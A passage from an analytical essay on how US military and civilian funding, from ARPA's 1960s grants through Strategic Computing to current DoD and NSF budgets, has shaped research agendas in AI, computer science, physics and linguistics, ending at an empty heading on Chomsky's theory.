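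Dependence can also change quickly. UT News' *UT Holds No. 1 Ranking for Research Funded by National Science Foundation* (2026) gives the University of Texas at Austin's results from the fiscal 2025 survey, released in November 2026. The university's DoD-funded research rose from $249 million to $393 million in one year, which accounts for nearly all the growth in its federal funding. It also led the country in NSF-funded research, with $182 million, less than half the defence figure. Much of the increase in DoD funding probably reflects the university's large semiconductor project for the DoD and industry, so it is weak evidence about AI funding.

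### Companies pay for little but write many papers

Businesses paid for $188 million of university computing research in fiscal 2024, about a sixth of what the DoD paid. Companies would seem to be a minor influence on academic AI if judged by grants alone.

Authorship gives a very different impression. In natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, 27.65 per cent of papers from 2000 to 2024 had at least one author with an industry affiliation. The two figures are compatible because companies do most of their research in their own laboratories, at their own expense. When a company scientist writes a paper with a professor, or a doctoral student spends a summer at a company, most of the cost does not appear in the university's accounts. A company can therefore affect what academics study through jobs, computing power and joint projects without awarding a grant.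 However, an industry affiliation does not show that the company chose the topic, and a paper written entirely inside a company is not university research.

Acknowledgements may help connect the two kinds of figure. Authors usually thank the agencies that paid them, so counting acknowledgements can link a sponsor to particular papers and topics, which survey totals cannot do. The method has gaps that directly affect estimates of defence funding. A paper with no acknowledgement may have had no outside sponsor, or its authors may have forgotten to mention one, and company researchers paid from their employer's budget have no grant to report. A paper that thanks both DARPA and NSF counts once for each, even if one paid for four students and the other for a conference trip. Authors who use a data set that DARPA paid for, but who hold no DARPA grant, normally do not thank the agency. A count of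 acknowledgements therefore measures how many papers credit a sponsor, which may be far from proportional to what the sponsor spent.

### Where the budgets are heading

The DoD overtook NSF in 2016 as a sponsor of university research across all fields. In fiscal 2014 NSF paid for $5.1 billion of this research and the DoD for $4.9 billion. By 2024 the DoD was paying for $10.2 billion and NSF for $7.2 billion. After inflation, the DoD's funding grew by roughly 60 per cent over the decade and NSF's by about 8 per cent. Defence laboratories such as the one at Johns Hopkins may account for much of the difference.

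Changes in funding show up in new commitments before they show up in spending. Gowder reported for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI that most federal agencies committed less money to science and engineering at universities in fiscal 2024 than in 2023. The drop is at least partly due to timing. According to NCSES, many agencies did not finish committing their 2022 money until 2023, which inflated the 2023 figures.

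NSF had a different problem in fiscal 2026. With nine days of the year left, it was more than $1 billion behind on its grants, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). The government had also been cancelling many existing grants. An agency's budget is a poor guide to what laboratories receive if its staff do not award the money. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), dated 3 April, lists AI among the agency's cross-cutting investments, but Congress decides how much NSF gets, and its decision will affect laboratories only when new grants arrive.

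Defence funding has kept growing at some of the universities that already received most of it. At Penn State, DoD funding rose by $43.8 million in the year to mid-2026, according to Penn State (2026). Spending at its Applied Research Laboratory, which the DoD largely funds, rose by $48.2 million, while the university's total research spending rose by only $32.2 million. Research spending in the rest of the university therefore fell by about $16 million.

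The DoD's share of computing research can rise in this way without anyone deciding to expand it. If NSF's spending on university computing fell by a fifth from its 2024 level and every other agency's stayed the same, the DoD's share of federal money would rise from 44 to 48 per cent. The change would take a while to appear in the statistics, because universities spend a grant over several years. A professor whose NSF grant had just run out would notice much sooner, and would have more reason to consider applying for defence funding.

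## What changed when ARPA moved from open-ended grants to military applications?

In the 1960s ARPA gave a few universities large sums for AI research and let them decide how to spend most of the money. By the mid-1980s it had far more to offer, but it had built its main AI programme around a driverless vehicle, a cockpit assistant and a naval command system. Comparing the two periods is useful because the sponsor and several of the laboratories were the same. However, computers and the field itself had also changed a great deal, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the new funding terms.

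### Licklider's office

ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962, a year after President Kennedy called for better systems of military command and control. Its first head, J. C. R. Licklider, was a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers interactively instead of using them mainly for calculation. According to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), ARPA's director valued scientific merit above immediate military relevance and spent most of his time on missile defence. Licklider could therefore set his own agenda. He chose Ivan Sutherland as his successor, and the office kept broadly to the same vision under its next two heads, Robert Taylor and Lawrence Roberts.

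The office did not use peer review. An official with an idea had to convince only the head of the office and the director of ARPA, and the grant could run for several years. ARPA asked few questions after that. Allen Newell, a founder of AI who worked at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group told the agency only "in sort of general terms" what it planned to do, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

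The largest early grant paid for Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Licklider, an ARPA official, justified it to the military as research on command and control. He seems to have relabelled the project, since his real interest was time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once by switching between them so quickly that each seems to have it alone. About a third of the project's yearly budget of $2.3 million went to AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999).

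MIT already had a working time-sharing system in 1961, and NSF had paid for its design. ARPA then greatly expanded time-sharing. By 1967 twenty firms were competing to sell time on shared computers, and almost every mainframe sold in the mid-1970s used the technique. Researchers at Bell Laboratories found Project MAC's second system too complicated and wrote a simpler one called Unix.

ARPA turned small AI groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford into large laboratories. A fourth group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), built a mobile robot called Shakey. SRI described its goal in military terms, as machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment". But making Shakey work required basic research on planning, vision and language. The group's planning program, STRIPS, outlasted the robot. When ARPA's expectations later changed, SRI drew heavy criticism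 despite these results.

ARPA probably had little effect on AI's main questions in these years, because researchers had chosen them before it began funding the field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and the Air Force and the Navy paid for the first programs that Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon wrote. However, ARPA greatly increased the number of people who could work on those questions. Newell said support on this scale had not been "in our wildest imaginings".

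No other sponsor was likely to have supported AI research as ARPA did. IBM had taken part in the earliest work, but an internal report in about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI research. NSF was mostly buying computers for other sciences, and in 1967 its computing office spent $11.3 million of its $12.8 million budget on university computing services. Without ARPA, AI research would probably have progressed much more slowly, in a smaller field.

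### Who was left out

ARPA funded only a few groups. The National Research Council describes a two-tier system, with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and SRI at the top and nine universities below them, including Maryland, Texas and Massachusetts. Unlike NSF, ARPA did not have to spread its money around the country. Taylor could not remember the office ever funding one person's work, and explained that individual researchers could find support elsewhere. Researchers who needed their own large computer were less able to do so.

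The same small community supplied the agency's staff. Licklider helped an MIT colleague develop the proposal for Project MAC, apparently reviewed it without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman found little evidence that anyone had complained of favouritism. They worry more about conformity, since researchers whose ideas were disliked at a few leading centres would have had trouble getting funded, published or hired.

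It is hard to say which ideas lost out. Roland and Shiman report that even researchers outside ARPA's circle tended to think its agenda reasonable, but that would not reflect the views of people who had left the field for lack of money. In speech recognition, the methods that eventually worked best came from mathematics and statistics rather than mainstream AI, though ARPA funded some of the crucial early work on them at Carnegie Mellon.

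Concentrating funding in favoured laboratories had one unexpected benefit. ARPA trained many more students than those laboratories could employ, and it did little to help them continue the same work elsewhere. The National Research Council points out that many therefore took ARPA's tools and methods into civilian research and industry.

### The Mansfield Amendment

The terms began to tighten in 1969, when Roberts took over the office and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which made AI spending easier for Congress to see and question. As opposition to the Vietnam War grew, Senator Mike Mansfield added a restriction on research to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1970, which became law on 19 November 1969.

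The Mansfield Amendment barred the DoD from using money authorised by the act for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function or operation. A basic study could still qualify if its military connection was plain enough, although Roland and Shiman describe the amendment as a ban on basic research. Few studies of how machines might reason would have met this requirement easily.

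Congress dropped the strict wording the following year. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (Berkeley Study Group, 1981) reports that the replacement required only "a potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. This standard was much easier to meet, because nearly any AI project has some potential military use. It was also harder to challenge, because an outsider could dispute whether a connection was direct and apparent but could hardly dispute the secretary's opinion.

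Popular histories often misdate the amendment to 1973, immediately before the AI cutbacks of the mid-1970s, which makes it look like their direct cause. The strict version had been gone for more than two years by then.

### Did the law change the research?

Some programme managers thought the amendment only required them to rewrite project descriptions, and the National Research Council concluded that they were often right. Roberts recalled that ARPA wrote its submissions to Congress on AI to stress the possible impact instead of the theory. Researchers were making a similar case. *Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Defense* (1973), a draft that was in the computer files of John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, that August, reviewed progress in the field and discussed applications of concern to the department. This evidence does not show that researchers changed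 their experiments.

But Roberts also said that the amendment had made the office do more development work relative to research. The office's budget shifted the same way, from entirely basic research (category 6.1) in the 1960s to 42 per cent basic and 58 per cent applied by fiscal 1980. This shift is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of the applied money went to two big construction projects run by companies, the ARPANET computer network and the ILLIAC IV supercomputer. The basic share could therefore fall without any AI laboratory changing its work. The National Research Council found that AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell in this period, although ARPA began to ask for more reports and more tangible results.

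Some basic research moved to NSF, whose computing office raised its spending on such work from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973. This made up for only part of the DoD's cuts. Projects that kept the same research questions at NSF had a new sponsor but no new agenda, so the law mainly affected projects that found no other sponsor, and nobody seems to have counted those.

The Berkeley Study Group, which campaigned against military research, reported that DoD support for basic research in all fields fell by nearly half after inflation between 1965–66 and the mid-1970s. Support peaked three years before the amendment passed, so the law cannot explain all of the decline. The group also quoted George Gamota, the Pentagon's director for research, who said in 1980 that the amendment had "absolutely not" stopped the department from supporting basic research. However, Gamota was trying to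 win universities back, and he was describing the softened version of the amendment.

The evidence of steering is better for the years after 1975, when George Heilmeier became director of DARPA, as the agency was by then called. He wanted to know what was new about each proposal, how to measure its success and what its milestones were. By his own account, a delegation of AI researchers told him his job was to give money to good people and not ask questions, and he refused. Heilmeier cut basic research in AI and pushed the field towards applications such as a simulated command centre for the Navy, while research on computer networks, which already had clear military uses, did well.

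Unlike a general law, Heilmeier could choose between projects, and the funding followed his choices. His record suggests that the military began connecting AI research to specific objectives and products several years before the 1980s, when *Computing, research, and war*, an article in a computing society's journal, says the change began.

### The plan for Strategic Computing

Robert Kahn, who became head of the computing office in 1979, wanted to restore its basic research budget. He thought that chips, computer designs and AI were ready for rapid progress, and that together they could produce intelligent machines. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build such machines first, which gave Congress a reason to fund the work.

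Kahn wanted to fund the technology and let uses emerge from it. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981, did not think he could win support for that plan in Washington. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had recently joined the agency, to rewrite the plan around military systems. The resulting document, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

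| Application | Service | Intended use | Main AI research needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Scout across country without a driver | Vision, route planning |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Help a pilot monitor the aircraft, judge threats and choose tactics | Fast expert systems, speech recognition in a noisy cockpit |
| Battle management | Navy | Assess threats to a fleet and compare possible responses | Expert systems, natural language |

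DARPA expected each application to "pull" research along by creating demands that existing technology could not meet. For example, planners calculated that the vehicle would need an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) that had about 6,500 rules and applied 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second, so the vehicle needed a system 70 to 140 times as fast. Its vision system would need a computer hundreds or thousands of times as fast as ordinary machines, and small enough to fit on board. These figures became targets for chip designers, computer architects and AI laboratories, so the vehicle could affect the research of university groups that did not work on it directly.

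Politics strongly influenced the choice of applications, because DARPA wanted them to involve all three services. Kahn first proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have had no obstacles to avoid and would have relied mainly on planning and sensor data analysis. But the Navy already had secret research programmes on underwater navigation, so Kahn reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the Army. A land vehicle has to recognise roads, trees and ditches, so vision became its most important capability. The Navy's earlier secret work was therefore part of the reason university vision groups had a place in the programme.

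#### Where the money went

The sales pitch centred on the three applications, but they accounted for only $6 million of the $50 million planned for fiscal 1984 and $27 million of the $150 million planned for fiscal 1986. More than half was for what DARPA called the technology base, meaning chips, computer designs and AI. Roland and Shiman say that Kahn conceived the programme as a source of patronage for the computer researchers he regarded as family. On this view, Strategic Computing relabelled research funding on a very large scale. Cooper's intention was different, as he also hoped to use the applications to steer the office's research funding, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

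The National Research Council's figures for all federal spending on AI research show how the balance changed:

| Federal AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, DARPA | 21.6 | 36 |
| Basic, other DoD | 10.5 | 15 |
| Basic, other agencies | 12 | 35 |
| Applied, all agencies | 61.5 | 188 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |
| Basic as share of total | 42% | 31% |

Basic research got a smaller share of a much larger budget, and its funding nearly doubled before inflation. A professor who wanted to study the foundations of AI had more federal money to apply for in 1988 than in 1984. The military applications took much money from basic research only if Congress would have given AI the same total without them, and Cooper's difficulty in selling Kahn's original plan suggests that it would not have. The council warns that the line between basic and applied spending was somewhat arbitrary.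 The programme also paid for a lot of industrial work. Universities were to do much of the advanced AI research, and companies were to build the applications.

### What the programme delivered

DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing before ending it in 1993. Roland and Shiman, who wrote a history of the programme, conclude that it never achieved the machine intelligence promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. DARPA commissioned their book but later withdrew its support, and they never got full access to the agency's records. They had little reason to flatter DARPA, but they relied heavily on interviews with people who had worked on the programme.

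Research on natural language met or beat its targets. Expert systems did less well. DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose system that engineers could adapt to almost any task, but researchers had to build each system for a particular task. Vision fell furthest short. By the middle of 1986 the programme was supporting 13 vision projects. Two contributed directly to the vehicle, which the defence company Martin Marietta was building, and eleven to a vision system that Carnegie Mellon was putting together for it. Faster computers did not solve the problem, because researchers still lacked methods for interpreting camera images. In 1987 DARPA dropped its aim of producing, by 1993, machine vision good enough for reconnaissance in a changing environment.

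The applications changed some research agendas. In the late 1970s, DARPA's vision programme mainly concerned interpreting photographs. Strategic Computing gave researchers a different problem, guiding a moving vehicle in real time. Some AI researchers came to call the 1980s "years of distraction" because the demonstrations had tied them to overly concrete promises. This is direct testimony that researchers adapted their work, although disappointed people may exaggerate how much they would otherwise have achieved.

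Researchers also influenced DARPA's choice of military applications. Newell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had worked on a computer system for an aircraft carrier in the 1970s. The university proposed continuing that work under Strategic Computing, and DARPA then persuaded the Navy to take the project.

The military got some practical benefit from the research it funded. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, developers tested battle-management software on the same data commanders were receiving, and naval officers told them what to improve. A former director of ARPA later said that one AI program, which helped plan the movement of troops and equipment in the 1991 Gulf War, had justified the agency's entire investment in AI. A former director is not a neutral judge, and the National Research Council, which reports the remark, did not try to assess the military benefits.

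### The dispute of the 1980s

Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 1986 that the military had gained too much control over his field. His main evidence was that NSF's share of funding for basic research in academic computer science had fallen from 69 per cent in 1976 to about 31 per cent in 1985. The DoD's lead was even larger when applied research was included. In a shorter article, *Military direction of academic CS research*, he assumed that industry, states and other sources provided $25 million, since he had no exact data for them, and concluded that military agencies directed most academic research in computer science.

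Thompson reported that most of Berkeley's theorists had just taken a 15 per cent cut in their NSF grant, which he read as a message that even theorists must apply to the DoD. He also said that Strategic Computing researchers had to submit papers to their sponsor 30, 60 or even 90 days before publication, and that in 1981 DARPA had asked universities to keep foreigners away from chip-design equipment. Caltech agreed, while Berkeley, Stanford and MIT refused. Thompson could accept individuals modifying their research somewhat for a sponsor, but he objected to a whole field marching "to a military drum". He added that computer scientists were reluctant to criticise big military programmes because they depended on them.

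The National Research Council found that DoD funding for mathematics and computer science had reached a two-decade low in 1975, so Thompson's comparison began when NSF's share was unusually high. The DoD was partly regaining a position it had held in the 1960s. NSF's computing budget quadrupled between 1973 and 1985, a large increase even after inflation, but its share fell because military spending grew faster. Thompson's figure for 1985 is close to NSF's share of federal computing money in fiscal 2024, although his covers only basic research.

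The bigger weakness is the word "directed", because Thompson inferred who was in charge from who paid. The National Research Council's account of another DARPA programme, on chip design, suggests that a sponsor's share of the money is a poor guide to how much it controls. From 1978 the agency let researchers shape much of that programme, put no restrictions on publication and accepted work with only an indirect connection to defence. The results included the processor designs and workstations behind Sun Microsystems and other civilian companies. DARPA was running the chip programme on these terms only a few years before it tied AI to three military systems.

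The cut to theory grants is stronger evidence, because theorists had few other sources of funding. In 1979 NSF said it provided about 80 per cent of the support for most theoretical computer science. A theorist who lost NSF money had good reason to look for a problem that the DoD would pay for. But Thompson only presumed that similar cuts had happened elsewhere, and he gave no example of a theorist who had changed topics as a result.

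Terry Winograd, an AI researcher at Stanford, raised similar concerns in an essay on Strategic Computing and the universities. Joel Yudken and Barbara Simons completed a study of federal funding in 1989 for a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. Their preliminary report found that support for computer science from the four main federal sponsors had grown from just over $50 million in 1976 to more than $500 million, according to The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*. The report also said that serious questions had arisen about the Defense Department's large influence.

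Prices roughly doubled over those years, so the real increase was closer to fivefold. Much of the money went to companies and government laboratories. Universities historically received a little over a third of the DoD's spending on computer science research, according to the National Academies' *Institutional Infrastructure of Academic CS&E* (1992).

The National Academies broadly agreed with the critics that DARPA had often played a key part in defining the field's research agendas, through programme managers who identified military needs and got researchers interested in them. But they saw this more as a strength than a problem. They also identified a cause of tighter control that had little to do with military applications. Since the mid-1980s, DARPA had had to award even basic research contracts by competition. More universities won money as a result, but they had to define more precisely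 what they would deliver.

### Thompson's prediction about ARPANET

Thompson wrote that most federal money for computer networking over the previous five years had gone into turning ARPANET into a military network, MILNET, and that civilians would get little benefit from the research. He expected that without strong federal support, private companies would produce a "tower of Babel" in which university machines running Unix could not communicate with personal computers.

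The market fairly soon provided almost exactly the connection that Thompson had thought it would not. Kahn and another computer scientist, Vinton Cerf, had already designed TCP/IP, a set of rules for exchanging data between different networks that worked as well for civilians as for soldiers. ARPANET had switched to it in 1983. NSF built a civilian network, NSFNET, which linked hundreds of colleges and universities by 1992. Researchers at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, the successor to Project MAC, wrote the first version of TCP/IP for personal computers, and a company that grew out of their work sold it to ordinary users.

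However, he was right that a civilian agency would have to pay. By fiscal 1992, NSF was spending $25.8 million a year on NSFNET. NSF might have started earlier, but the Nixon administration sharply limited its work on networks in the 1970s because it considered networks a matter for private business. DARPA's research proved useful to civilians partly because another government agency paid to spread it.

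In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen wondered what might have happened if Strategic Computing had supported networking instead of AI. He pointed out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with virtually no financial support while DARPA was spending huge sums on AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since the web runs on an internet that DARPA had spent years developing, but it does show how hard it was to predict which technology would succeed. Networking had met Heilmeier's demand for military usefulness better than AI had, and it turned out to be worth far more to civilians.

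## Can funding steer researchers who feel no pressure?

Researchers with defence grants often say that nobody told them what to study. Even if they are right, the sponsor may have changed what their university studies, because an agency that receives far more proposals than it can fund can influence research by choosing among them, with little need to give orders. Long-running arguments about engineering at Stanford, physics across the United States and linguistics at MIT centre on how much such statements prove.

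### The Stanford contracts

In 1971, at the height of the protests against the Vietnam War, a group from a programme of student-initiated courses at Stanford tried to settle a dispute there over military research. Opponents said scientists had a moral duty to refuse it. Defenders replied that the DoD chose projects purely on merit and that the researchers were simply looking for the truth. The group examined every DoD contract active at the university on 9 February 1971. *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974), published in *Science*, reports that there were 111. Of these, 96 were for research, worth $12.6 million in total, and 15 were for development, worth $1.5 million.

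The group set two descriptions of each contract side by side. One was from the university's side and drew on the researcher's proposal, the contract and a questionnaire. The other was the sponsor's short entry in the Defense Documentation Center, written by the official who monitored the project. The group also invited the researchers to comment. It then used code numbers in the sponsors' entries to match the contracts to each armed service's published research objectives. It matched all but six, although it had to make educated guesses for the Army's contracts.

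The two descriptions of a project often differed greatly on its purpose. The sponsor's entry tended to give a specific military purpose, which the researcher's proposal largely left out.

In the best-known example, William Spicer was studying amorphous semiconductors, whose atoms lack the regular arrangement of a crystal, to learn how their electronic properties differed from those of crystals. In its entry, the Army Research Office connected this work to the way materials in night-viewing devices emit electrons. Spicer called the entry "a misstatement of the facts" and said that nobody could draw such a connection from his proposal, reports or publications. He later answered more carefully that the materials in night-vision equipment were so unlike his that a contribution was very doubtful, though he couldn't rule it out. He added that any contribution was no more likely to have come from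 his Army work than from research funded by NSF or NASA.

Army officials defended the entry. Robert Mace, who monitored the contract, said that staff wrote these statements because Congress wanted proof of military relevance, but that the statements described the principles the Army was already using to award money. John Dawson, the office's chief scientist, said that whether research is basic depends on who is looking at it. He understood why Spicer didn't recognise his work in the description, but thought he was wrong to deny any connection.

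Spicer must have known that the Army was interested in the subject, because the proceedings of an Army conference on night vision include his paper. The director of the Army's Night Vision Laboratory opened the conference with the hope that talks by the laboratory's staff would give professors "a chance to tailor research" to help the laboratory, but there is no sign that Spicer adapted his work in response.

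#### Two reviews and a long queue

Proposals went through two reviews at the same time. Referees picked by the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council judged scientific merit, and scientists at a military laboratory working on related equipment judged whether the research would help them. The DoD funded a proposal only if it passed both reviews.

DoD officials told the group that their agencies received between four and ten proposals for each one they accepted. An agency could therefore fill its whole programme with militarily useful research if between a tenth and a quarter of the proposals, depending on the ratio, were both good and useful. Most proposals were unsolicited, so the professors had thought of the projects themselves, or at least believed they had. Officials quite often suggested projects too, but Glantz and Albers found "no arm-twisting" when a professor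 wasn't interested.

Sometimes the sponsor did not even need the researcher's results. The Navy supported a superconducting particle accelerator at Stanford although most of the physics done with it had no apparent military use. The Navy was interested in the accelerator's refrigerator, because learning to cool equipment on that scale to the temperature of liquid helium promised more compact and efficient radar and electronic warfare systems. The physicists could choose their own experiments, and the Navy would still learn what it wanted to know about cooling.

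#### The department's reply

The DoD answered in a September 1971 position paper that one should expect the descriptions to differ, because it did not ask professors to explain the military relevance of their work, while its own staff used the entries to screen projects for relevance. It accepted that the Mansfield Amendment had pushed staff to explain that relevance more carefully. Edward Reilley, an assistant director of defence research, told a reporter that no professor could know the department's needs well, and that requiring a statement from researchers would "advertise" its weaknesses.

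This is a good explanation of why the descriptions differed. It also supports much of the critics' case, since it shows that officials judged projects partly on a criterion that the researchers did not have to think about.

Across all the contracts, selection is a better explanation than relabelling. A military laboratory could block a proposal before the award, and most of the contracts dated from before the amendment that made officials write more about relevance. Taken alone, the night-vision entry could still be relabelling by the Army's staff rather than by the researcher. The Army would have changed nothing if officials had approved Spicer's work because it was good physics and thought of night vision afterwards.

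The evidence of adaptation is much thinner. Stanford's engineering school advised researchers to keep in close touch with their sponsors, and noted that a sponsor's personal interest was most valuable "when contract renewal time again approaches". Glantz and Albers concluded that the availability of money had biased scientists' choice of projects. But they had no rejected proposals to compare with the successful ones, and no record of what the researchers had planned before they applied, so they could not measure how much the researchers' choices had changed.

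They also could not show that a civilian sponsor would have chosen differently, though the DoD officials they interviewed believed it would have. The officials thought that NSF would probably have spent the laser physics money on other types of projects, and that theoretical statistics could not have developed in the same areas without the department. People who run a programme tend to believe it matters, but the officials were still surprisingly frank with a group of critics.

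### Was there a purer physics to distort?

The historian Paul Forman made a bolder claim about physics in 1987. According to his figures, which Kaiser (2020) sets out in *Cold War Classroom*, defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian NSF in between. Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission as defence-related because this nominally civilian agency was responsible for nuclear weapons.

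Total funding for basic physics also rose about 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. If defence agencies supplied 98 per cent of that, all other sources together supplied roughly half of what the whole field had received before the war (2 per cent of 25 is 0.5). A physicist who refused defence money would have had to rely on that smaller amount, at a time when experiments increasingly needed large accelerators. Physicists knew how closely their field was tied to defence. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, wrote that a great part of the country's physical research had related to national security for fifteen years.

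Forman argued that this money had changed what physicists did. He wrote that they had "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", when their patrons valued it only for its practical use. Stuart Leslie argued something similar in his 1993 book on MIT and Stanford. According to the summary in *Science policy and the Cold War*, he held that military technologies had "defined the critical problems" for a generation of scientists and engineers, as well as where they went to work.

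Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990, in *Cold war and hot physics*. He accepted that defence-related agencies were the main patrons of the country's civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he objected to Forman's assumption that the military had diverted physicists from a purer physics. Kevles argued that no such physics ever existed, and that physicists' choice of problems has always depended on their instruments, employers and times.

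Kevles argues persuasively that the idea of distortion requires some undistorted physics as a standard. But a claim of steering doesn't require one, because physicists with NSF money might have chosen different problems without choosing purer ones. Forman's percentages can't show whether they would have, just as Thompson's funding shares for computer science couldn't show who directed the research. According to an essay in Berfrois, historians who follow military money also tend to leave out research that military and intelligence agencies had little interest in. This can make science as a whole look more military than it was.

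#### How crowded classrooms changed quantum mechanics

Kaiser, a historian of physics at MIT, calls Forman's account "dollar determinism". He finds it one-dimensional and says it leaves out how money could affect ideas. His own research suggests one way, which involved no military instructions.

Before World War II, American physicists taught quantum mechanics partly as a philosophical subject. Examiners at Caltech asked doctoral students about the role of the observer and the meaning of the uncertainty principle. Such questions quickly disappeared after the war. Caltech students kept a shared notebook about their oral exams, and in the early 1950s one complained that studying "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless because the examiners only wanted to see certain problems solved.

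Physicists had not solved the puzzles. Nor was wartime habit a full explanation, since several veterans of the bomb and radar projects went back to teaching the subject in the old way. Kaiser also looked for a link between how a department taught quantum mechanics and where its graduates found jobs, and found none. The size of the class, however, went closely with the style of teaching. He compared lecture notes from graduate courses in the mid-1950s:

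| Style of course | Average enrolment | Share of notes on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | 12.7 | 12.8% |
| Pragmatic | 39.3 | 2.6% |

A professor with forty students can mark calculations much faster than essays. Stanford's rapidly growing physics department even used a true-or-false general examination for nearly twenty years. Kaiser also examined 33 graduate textbooks published between 1949 and 1978, which contained 6,261 problems. While enrolments were growing, about 10 per cent of the problems required an answer in words. After enrolments collapsed around 1970, the share rose to nearly half.

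The pressure also affected research. Berkeley refused tenure to Roland Good, who worked on the foundations of quantum theory, partly because his work could not "readily be used for Ph.D. theses". The department had a great many graduate students and needed professors who could supply them with topics.

The government had helped to create those numbers because it regarded physicists as a military resource. An act passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 provided about $1 billion for education in fields considered useful for defence. It paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in its first four years. No official seems to have wanted physicists to stop discussing the meaning of quantum mechanics. If Kaiser is right, many of them stopped anyway, and a professor like Good would have blamed the department's workload rather than the Pentagon.

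The comparison between courses shows only a correlation, and Kaiser warns against reading the numbers too precisely, but evidence from abroad supports the link. Enrolments grew similarly in Canada and Britain, which used similar textbooks. Western European universities faced little enrolment pressure after the war, and their textbooks kept long sections on philosophy. Kaiser offers this explanation as an alternative to Forman's, but it arguably makes government money more important, because the money affected even which questions students learned to consider proper.

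### What the armed services bought from linguists

The fiercest of these disputes concerns Noam Chomsky, who joined MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics in 1955 to work on a machine translation project. He became the most influential linguist of his time and, from the 1960s, one of the best-known opponents of the Vietnam War. His early theory described a language with explicit rules that generate its sentences. These included transformations, which turn one structure into another. One transformation relates "the dog chased the cat" to "the cat was chased by the dog".

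In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the book that made his name, Chomsky thanked the Army, Air Force and Navy for their support. Knight (2010) notes in *Extraordinary double-act of Noam Chomsky* that Chomsky also thanked NSF and the Eastman Kodak company, so military money was not the only kind available to him.

Much of the linguists' military-funded work looks remote from war. In a 2019 reply to his critic Chris Knight (in Chomsky and Knight), Chomsky says one colleague was writing a grammar of Hidatsa, a Native American language, another was writing a grammar of Korean, and a third was studying how Turkish forms nouns from verbs. In *Chomsky responds to Chris Knight's book, 'Decoding Chomsky'* (2016), he wrote that the military paid for almost all of MIT, including the music department, and took no part in what people did there. If so, the services are unlikely to have reviewed each project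 for relevance the way they did at Stanford.

He also said that there was "zero military work on campus", which is harder to accept. In 1971 an Army magazine credited the Research Laboratory of Electronics, where he worked, with contributions to missile guidance and advanced radar antennas. The laboratory could do this military work without asking its linguists to help.

#### English for command systems

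The military had a much more definite aim at the MITRE Corporation, which MIT and the Air Force set up in 1958 to develop air defence and command systems. Officers at the time had to use a special language to question a computer. A MITRE group under Donald Walker hoped to let them use ordinary English, and based its program on Chomsky's grammar.

Knight has collected documents about the project on the blog Science and Revolution. Two MITRE papers from 1963 name Chomsky as a consultant and describe the goal as making natural language "an operational language for command and control". At least ten MIT linguistics students worked at MITRE, often in the summer. Samuel Jay Keyser, an Air Force lieutenant and one of the project's linguists, proposed an English control language in a 1965 article, with examples such as "The bomber the fighter attacked landed safely." Air Force Colonel Edward Gaines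 said in 1971 that the service had sponsored linguistics to build command systems that could understand questions in English.

Those documents establish what the sponsor hoped for. The students' memories are a better guide to what the linguists actually did. Barbara Partee, who became a distinguished linguist herself, recalled having "total freedom", provided that the work concerned topics of potential interest to the Air Force. Keyser, according to Chomsky, was busy with Chaucer. Another former student told Knight that everybody could choose a topic, but that Walker realised he would have to get them to produce a grammar and a parser together "in order to convince the generals". (A parser is a program that works out the structure of a sentence.)

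That last recollection is the clearest evidence in the dispute that researchers adapted their work to the sponsor, although it comes from someone who insisted that the group had been free. On this account, the students wrote a grammar and a parser together at that time because of the sponsor, though Chomsky calls such work standard linguistics and they might well have done it at some point anyway.

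Some linguistics research was also relabelled as military work. Partee remembered Walker arguing for hiring linguists because, in a nuclear war, the generals would be underground with some computers, and it would be easier to teach the computers English than to teach the generals to program. She was never sure whether anyone believed this. Students told one another that it was better for defence money to go to linguistics than to weapons. In another post on Science and Revolution, Knight concedes that some military justifications of the period may have been spurious, and adds that the Pentagon wouldn't have minded as long as enough projects proved useful. This project did not prove useful, and Anthony Debons, a former Air Force colonel, wrote in 1971 that Chomsky's theories had not yet led to "any appreciable success" in military systems.

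### Did the money change Chomsky's theory?

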